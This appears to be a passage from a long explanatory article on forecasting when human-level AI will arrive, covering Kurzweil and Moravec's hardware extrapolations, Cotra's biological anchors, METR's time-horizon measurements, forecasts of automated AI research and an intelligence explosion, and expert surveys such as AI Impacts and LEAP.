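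The choice of a billion matters more than this discrepancy. The next table uses the appendix's formula with yearly spending fixed at a trillion dollars. Kurzweil published only one of these dates, 2049, for the price of a machine equal to humanity.

| New machines each year, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
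| A trillion times | 2055 |

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity would happen only once machines have a billionfold advantage. A ratio that large might mark the date by which something dramatic must have happened, but Kurzweil presents it as the date of the event itself. The website of *The Singularity Is Near* describes machines that redesign themselves faster and faster until unenhanced people can no longer follow. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and can do this, sixteen years is a long time for the process to take. If it cannot, having more machines may not help. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's new machines with all living brains, when he should count every machine in use, though the error is small if computers last only a few years.

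### Why a wrong brain estimate barely moves the date

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, but the forecasts made from them give similar dates because the date in the crossing formula depends on the logarithm of the estimate. An estimate 10,000 times higher requires log₂(10,000) = 13.3 more doublings. If each doubling takes 1.5 years, the forecast date is only about 20 years later.

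The table starts from the 10⁹ calculations per second that $1,000 bought in 2005 and shows when the same sum would buy a brain.

| Brain estimate | Doubling every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2022 | 2030 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2035 | 2050 | 2065 |

In the middle column, any estimate of the brain's computing power between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ gives a date between 2030 and 2050. Two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 can therefore seem to confirm each other if they use the same price trend. This is one reason such forecasts fall close together.

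Kurzweil regarded this insensitivity as a strength. He wrote that underestimating the brain's computing power a thousandfold would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and a billionfold error would delay it by about 21. His delays are shorter than those in the table because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. The reasoning is sound if the trend continues, but it makes the date depend mainly on the trend instead of the brain estimate. With a brain estimate of 10¹⁶, changing the doubling time from 1.5 to two years delays the crossing by twelve years, which is longer than the delay from a hundredfold error in the brain estimate.

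The assumed budget shifts the forecast date, as the brain estimate does. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars on a computer spends a million times as much as the buyer of a $1,000 home computer, so it reaches the target 20 doublings, or 30 years, sooner. Moravec's four forecasts show how much difference this makes. A date for brain-like power in a home computer is a poor guide to when a government or a large company could have it.

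### Cotra's biological anchors

A machine with the brain's computing power would still need to be trained. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the total computation needed to train a system, not the computing speed needed to run it. Her 2020 report was about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

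The report's "biological anchors" are different guesses at how much computation training would require. One is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and another is the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Others are based on a neural network comparable to the brain and vary the length of the tasks it must learn, because feedback on a task that takes months arrives much more slowly than feedback on one that takes seconds. Cotra weighted the anchors, combined them into a probability distribution, and compared it with the computation developers could afford each year. She accounted for falling chip prices, rising budgets, and algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.

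The median in Cotra's report was around 2050. Two years later she moved her own median forward to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) puts the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected. Possible regulation and the huge investments required were reasons for a later date. Her figures imply that the chance rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only one a year in the 2040s. One reader found this drop too steep, in the comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*.

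Even 2040 now looks late to many people who accept her method. Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's assumptions had the effective computation for training, which includes improvements in algorithms, growing 3.6-fold a year. The research organisation Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold growth. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train, and the target was about twelve powers of ten away. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, that distance takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes less than 12. (Cotra's full model gave a later date than 2042 because it has the growth of budgets slowing down.)

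Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when their efficiency tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to about two and a half years because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found instead that progress was fastest at the frontier, where most improvements had yet to be made. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

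Davidson published a version in 2023 that allows AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox put Epoch's measurements into it in 2025 and got 2030. The anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that Cotra's result would barely have changed if she had kept only the anchor based on a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days. Alexander's conclusion that the method worked and one input was wrong is reasonable, though the 2030 forecast has not yet come true.

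In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with many criticisms of the report's details but thinks it usefully limits the range of plausible dates. It has been better at limiting late dates than early ones. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as soon as the typical forecaster now expects. Cotra has continued to revise her forecasts toward faster progress. By early 2026 she was at METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made that January already felt "much too conservative".

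### Complexity, software and the end of chip trends

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's software schedule in 2011. They argued that brain research slows as it advances because each step requires more specialised knowledge and new theory, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The neuroscientist David Linden accepted that data about the brain might grow exponentially but thought that insight grows only linearly, as it has in genetics, where understanding of genes has not kept pace with cheap sequencing.

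Kurzweil replied to Allen that the brain cannot be as complex as it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the relevant part compresses to about 25 million bytes, and the brain repeats the same patterns of connections billions of times. This limits the length of the design, but a short design can still be very hard to decipher, and much of what an adult brain does comes from learning. Allen and Linden had the better argument about neuroscience, but it mattered less than either side expected, because the developers of today's AI systems did not copy the brain. They trained large neural networks on text and images, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had worked out from brain scans, so if Kurzweil's 2029 forecast proves right, it will be for a different reason from the one he gave.

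Some history supports McCarthy's view that ideas matter more than hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L, with a planned speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, exceeded Moravec's brain estimate in the mid-2000s. Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ in 2011, when he had expected a supercomputer to do so. Neither machine brought human-level AI. Part of the delay arises because a computer fast enough to match the brain can still take too long to learn. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a computer exactly as fast as the brain would need thirty years to match that person's total brain computation. To finish in three months, it would have to be more than a hundred times faster.

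By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, thirty years of thinking comes to 10²³ calculations. Training GPT-3 took about as many, yet the model was far below human level. Either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought, or it learns more from each calculation than GPT-3 did. Both possibilities support Cotra's decision to use a wide range of anchors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any such range could help. He expected new ideas to change the amount of computation required in ways that no trend captures, just as extra effort could not have produced an aeroplane before people knew how to build one. Alexander thinks that no new idea had broken the trend by 2026 and that progress had been smooth enough to measure. But he considers Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates sound, which was that researchers would have decades to find better methods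 if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s.

Another objection is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could not continue forever. Kurzweil himself expected it to end by about 2020. He described integrated circuits as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, each of which took over as the last reached its limits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon, but engineers kept costs falling by running many processors in parallel and building chips for particular tasks, both of which Kurzweil had also foreseen.

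The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since steady growth eventually reaches any target. Alexander replied that she still had to calculate when growth would reach the target, and that larger budgets and better algorithms have made Moore's law less important than either of them expected. Moravec, by contrast, had seen AI researchers' budgets shrink as quickly as prices fell, which kept their computers at around a million instructions per second from the 1950s until about 1990.

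### Prices and predictions in 2026

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found that computing prices agreed fairly well with Moravec's graph. But at her estimate of $3 for a billion calculations per second, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹¹ per second, roughly a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2015.

Computers are still well short of Kurzweil's forecast. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card released in January 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for that year, a thousand times as much. AI systems can use much less precise 4-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia advertises a speed about thirty times higher, but even this is below Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, per $1,000. If performance per dollar continued to double every 1.5 years, the card's successors would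 reach that level around 2029 in 4-bit arithmetic and around 2036 in 32-bit. Moravec's less ambitious forecast of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030 looks accurate, or somewhat too cautious.

AI has come much closer to Kurzweil's schedule than computer prices have, because companies have spent enormous sums on training a single system. His forecast of human-level AI could therefore come true on time even though the price forecast it was based on failed.

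Kurzweil has not changed his dates. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, he predicts that AI will pass human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s. By 2045, people will connect their brains to it and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". In 2005 he gave a figure of a billion for that year, though it did not measure quite the same thing, since it compared a year's new machines with all human brains. But on his own figures, a target a thousand times lower should be reached about eight years sooner, and he still expects the singularity in 2045.

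## Forecasts from the measured progress of AI systems

Forecasters who expect human-level AI soon now usually measure what AI systems can do and extrapolate from that. Few still compare computer hardware with the brain, as Moravec and Kurzweil did.

### The time horizon

Their most common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The research group METR introduced it in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks mostly from software and machine learning, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. Each system makes about eight attempts at each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

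p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success at a task that takes people t hours, and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures task length by the time people need, regardless of how long the AI takes.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, shortened its estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).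 The horizon grows 3.3-fold each year if it doubles every seven months, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four.

The newest values are also the least certain. To measure a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report of February 2026, and good systems began to complete nearly all of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had added longer tasks in January, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest. METR therefore called values above 16 hours unreliable on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and listed Claude Mythos Preview, the leading system of spring 2026, at "at least" 16 hours.

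METR extended the range of its tests in November by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites figures from The Information showing that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

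The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data that allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by five to eight months. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time as well.

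### From two working days to a working year

A forecast from the time horizon uses the same crossing formula as Kurzweil's, with task length in place of the brain's computing power. To grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to increase by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. These would take 28 months at four months per doubling, reaching the target in the second half of 2028, or 49 months at seven months per doubling, reaching it in mid-2030. A horizon of one working week in autumn 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would also reach a working year in 2028.

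*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding affects software companies, extends METR's trend to the same 2,000 hours. It leaves out systems with horizons above 16 hours and says its dates assume that the trend continues. Its error bands reflect uncertainty from the choice of AI systems but not from the choice of tasks, which may matter more.

These dates are for a system that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule for higher success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its success rate halves with every additional h hours, as a radioactive substance decays:

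p = 2^(−t/h)

Under Ord's rule, an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks 1/69 as long. For a 16-hour horizon, the rule gives 5 hours at 80%, reasonably close to the 4 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview. The next table uses the measured value for 80% and Ord's rule for 99%.

| Success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | One working year, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
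|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Second half of 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% | 4 hours | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | Second half of 2030 | End of 2033 |

The reliability a system needs depends on the task. If a computer can easily check the result, a 50% success rate is good enough, because the user can run the system several times and keep an attempt that works. If nobody can judge a year-long project until it ends, relying on a system with a 50% success rate could waste the year.

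Researchers also do not agree on the task length at which AI becomes human-level. A study of METR's method, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relation has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Multiplying task length by the same factor therefore does not always add the same amount of difficulty, and going from month-long to year-long tasks may be harder or easier than going from hour-long to day-long ones.

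A person who can work for a month can usually work for a year, so later increases in the time horizon may be easier than earlier ones. A system that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of any length would have an infinite 50% horizon, and the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially to become infinite at a finite date. A curve of time horizons could therefore have a genuine t*. The system's intelligence would still be finite at that date, and t* would mark only the point where the time horizon stops being a useful measure.

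### Tests and real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that favour AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through the differences that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since programmers do plenty of work that a computer can check, but he is right that the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

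METR's November tests support his view. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check for success, and less well for choosing a research direction, where success takes a long time to confirm.

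In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside the companies. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI completes tasks for their own researchers, grouped by how long a person would need. From these figures, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap was predictable, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular software can be up to ten times faster.

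A gap of constant size would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening. The dates then depend on a growth rate that nobody has measured for long:

| Doubling time of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | One working year |
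|---|---|
| 4 months | Early 2031 |
| 7 months | Spring 2034 |
| 12 months | Late 2039 |

Naam does not publish these dates. They are illustrations that start from his figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, and they show how a forecaster who trusts results on real work more than benchmarks can get a date in the 2030s from the same AI systems.

In the company records, unlike in benchmarks, the tasks change over time, because researchers give AI harder and vaguer ones as it improves. The success rate for one-hour tasks could therefore stay flat from June to October even if the AI got better. Naam adjusts for ambiguous and impossible requests but cannot hold the difficulty constant. His data are strong evidence that METR's horizon is not the length of job that a company can already hand over to AI, but weaker evidence that AI has stopped improving quickly.

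### Forecasts of automated research

Most current forecasts are about AI research, because an AI that could do it might speed up its own development. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. It also announced a goal of building a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The company claimed to have met the first goal on time, by its own measurements. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gives March 2028 as its date for the automated researcher, which could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

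OpenAI's data show that it uses AI heavily but still depends on people. By mid-August its agents used 3.1 working days of computer time for every day of human labour. Yet more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI has the least evidence for the abilities that agents need to move from intern to researcher. Its March 2028 target also deserves less weight than a forecast by someone with no product to promote, because OpenAI sells AI.

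The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline matched the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Kokotajlo's forecasts later moved further into the future and then back again:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
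|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would do better using only AI than using the best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the change during 2026 was larger than the difference between the dates.

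The group first derived its dates from METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they do not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extend the trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. Uplift measures the effect on real work more directly than the time horizon does, but engineers are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them.

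More than twenty researchers reached a similar date in a paper of 28 September 2026 on a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that under some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. This is hardly independent support, because doubling from 16 hours every four months gives a similar date. Three working months are about 500 hours, or five doublings, which would end around the start of 2028.

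### Has AI doubled the pace of its own progress?

The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward in November because of a METR report on Anthropic. The company had set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said it did not believe it had reached that threshold, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic then invited METR to check.

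Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario had expected. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development.

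Infobae lists several warnings from METR in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. The estimate of the factor also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

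Outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found persuasive. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company's Sam McCandlish called the material proprietary. The acceleration has other possible causes. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

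METR's update two weeks later is also a reason for caution. Its plot of public systems still shows a doubling time close to four months, with no obvious sign of the halving that a doubled pace of progress would produce. The plot leaves out unreleased models, so the two results do not contradict each other. But adding Anthropic's speed-up to the recent four-month trend risks counting some of the same progress twice.

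An explosion requires acceleration that sustains itself, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues thought the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the report justifies earlier dates, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the further step to a technological singularity. He studies the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop. AI could reach a mathematical singularity only if its generation time shrank to zero, as the doubling times did in the hyperbolic town. If every round took at least a month, because training and testing the next system takes time, capability could still double in the first round, quadruple in the next and grow sixteenfold in the one after. That is much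 faster than exponential growth, but capability would be finite in every month. A finite explosion could still change the world beyond recognition, so Ord's result weakens forecasts of a t* more than warnings of rapid change.

Ord also expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason is that companies recently moved a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning started with a small share, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing budgets. Once it takes up a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. On this view, the four-month doubling time comes from a temporary boost, and the seven-month trend is the better guide.

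### Why the date may be 2030 or much later

Much of the recent progress has come from larger budgets, which cannot keep growing at the same rate. If the world spent 1% of its output on computing for AI and doubled the amount every year, it would spend its entire output this way in less than seven years. Growth has to slow well before then. Chip factories, power stations and transmission lines also take years to build, and the supply of skilled researchers cannot double every year. Many forecasters conclude that computing for AI will grow much more slowly from around 2030. If rapid growth in computing is enough to produce human-level AI, it should do so by about then. Otherwise, human-level AI could take much longer to arrive.

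A simplified example shows the effect on dates. At the start of 2027, nobody knows by what factor effective computation must still grow to produce human-level AI. The example assumes that effective computation grows tenfold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measured. In the last column, it grows tenfold a year until 2030 and then only doubles each year.

| Further growth needed | If tenfold growth continues | If growth slows in 2030 |
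|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1,000 times | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10,000 times | 2031 | 2033 |
| 1 million times | 2033 | 2040 |
| 100 million times | 2035 | 2046 |

Each additional factor of ten takes one year before the slowdown and 3.3 years afterwards. If a forecaster thinks the required growth is equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 million, the probability that human-level AI has arrived rises by 12.5 percentage points a year until 2030 and by under four points a year after that. The median date is 2033, although any single year before 2030 is three times as likely as 2033. A forecaster whose median is in the early 2030s may therefore expect human-level AI either before 2030 or in the distant future.

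Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar shape, with the yearly chance falling sharply after 2040, because she expected the money to run out later. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts have a long late tail partly because it projects that growth in computing power and human labour will slow over time.

The argument makes AI less likely to arrive in the years just after 2030 than it would be if growth continued, but it does not show that AI will arrive by 2030. The timing of the slowdown is also uncertain, since investors could lose patience in 2028, or AI could earn enough to pay for several more years of expansion. AI that does research could replace some of the missing human labour and find better algorithms, although it would still need computing power for experiments.

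Governments or companies could choose to slow progress earlier, but a partial restriction may achieve less than its supporters hope. When OpenAI tightened its security rules for Astra in August 2026, the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

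## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

To get a date from a trend in computing power or time horizons, a forecaster must decide what counts as human-level AI and whether the trend will continue. Surveys and forecasting platforms leave those decisions to many people and report the median answer. Most of the recent medians fall between 2028 and 2050. But in one of these surveys, researchers asked when every occupation would be automated gave a median of 2098.

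### How a survey produces a date

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of expert surveys, polling AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and judge whether such machines are feasible, even if nobody adopts them. They also assume that science continues without serious disruption, so their estimates don't account for a major war or a long halt to research.

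The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of the question. Some estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others get a few fixed numbers of years and estimate the chance of HLMI within each. Both versions ask about the same belief, but in 2016 respondents who estimated probabilities consistently gave later forecasts than those who estimated years.

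Each person's answers are a few points on a curve. AI Impacts fills in the rest with a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times, in which the chance that the wait lasts about t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers by choosing the shape k and scale θ that match them most closely. It then averages the curves, and the published median is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

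Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the median of their combined forecast is 2045, although three of the five think HLMI will probably come later.

The formula matters most for people who expect HLMI to take a long time. If someone gives it a 20% chance by the last year on the questionnaire, their median has to be estimated from the fitted curve. Tom Adamczewski later reworked the 2023 data and published his code, so anyone can try other curves and ways of averaging (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

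### The dates from 2016 to 2024

| Answers from | HLMI (every task) | Years away | Full automation (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2059 date comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* implies 2060 for the same survey. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed in the six years to 2022. Over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, it moved about twelve years earlier. It moved another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that.

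AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median of 2042 therefore reflects what respondents believed before most of the growth in time horizons that today's shorter forecasts rely on.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether such shifts respond to evidence or continue an old tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The forecasts in the two latest surveys fall in that range, at 24 and 18 years. But that tendency would keep the distance roughly constant, and the distance shrank by 27 years over an eight-year period. The respondents therefore probably reacted to evidence, though not necessarily by the right amount.

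The movement in forecasts seems less impressive when compared with an earlier survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median was already between 2040 and 2050. That survey asked about an easier target, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

### Tasks and occupations

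The AI Impacts surveys define full automation of labour as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task. Yet respondents placed it 56 years after HLMI in the 2024 survey and more than a century after HLMI in the 2022 survey.

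According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suggests that differences in the definitions and the questions contribute. The order of the questions is one plausible cause. People in the occupations group first estimate when several jobs, including AI researcher, will be automated, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last. After thinking about a hard case, they may well give a later date for the whole economy. People in the HLMI group have no such example to consider and may picture an average task.

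Whether the survey supports a date before 2050 depends on which group's estimate is used, and it is hard to say which is better. Press reports nearly always quote the HLMI figure. Grace, who leads the surveys, conceded in 2022 that leaving the occupations data out of the headline number biased it. The early end of the forecast also differs, with the 2023 survey giving a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

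A looser definition of AGI can move the expected date well before 2042. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it around 2029. The sample was small, and the percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities.

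### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's experts include computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. It also has about 60 superforecasters, who earned the title by predicting accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

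The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI will arrive. For these forecasts, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their corresponding date was 2047.

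Press summaries tend to drop the condition, which makes the forecasts look earlier than they are. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts' overall chances:

- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065

Their unconditional median is then around 2057, after the 2030–2050 period. This is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

The panel's date is later than that of AI Impacts, even though HLMI is in most respects harder to achieve, since it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The gap may arise because the forecasters are different people, or because the panelists are predicting a vote. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 may give a later date, thinking that half of the other panelists will need several more years to be convinced.

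Forecasts of a vote are also easy to misreport. For another question, the institute at first reported a 23% probability for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism, according to *Introducing LEAP*, it restored the original wording, which was that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario as the closest match. If everyone were certain of a 23% vote, the chance that a majority would choose the scenario would be zero.

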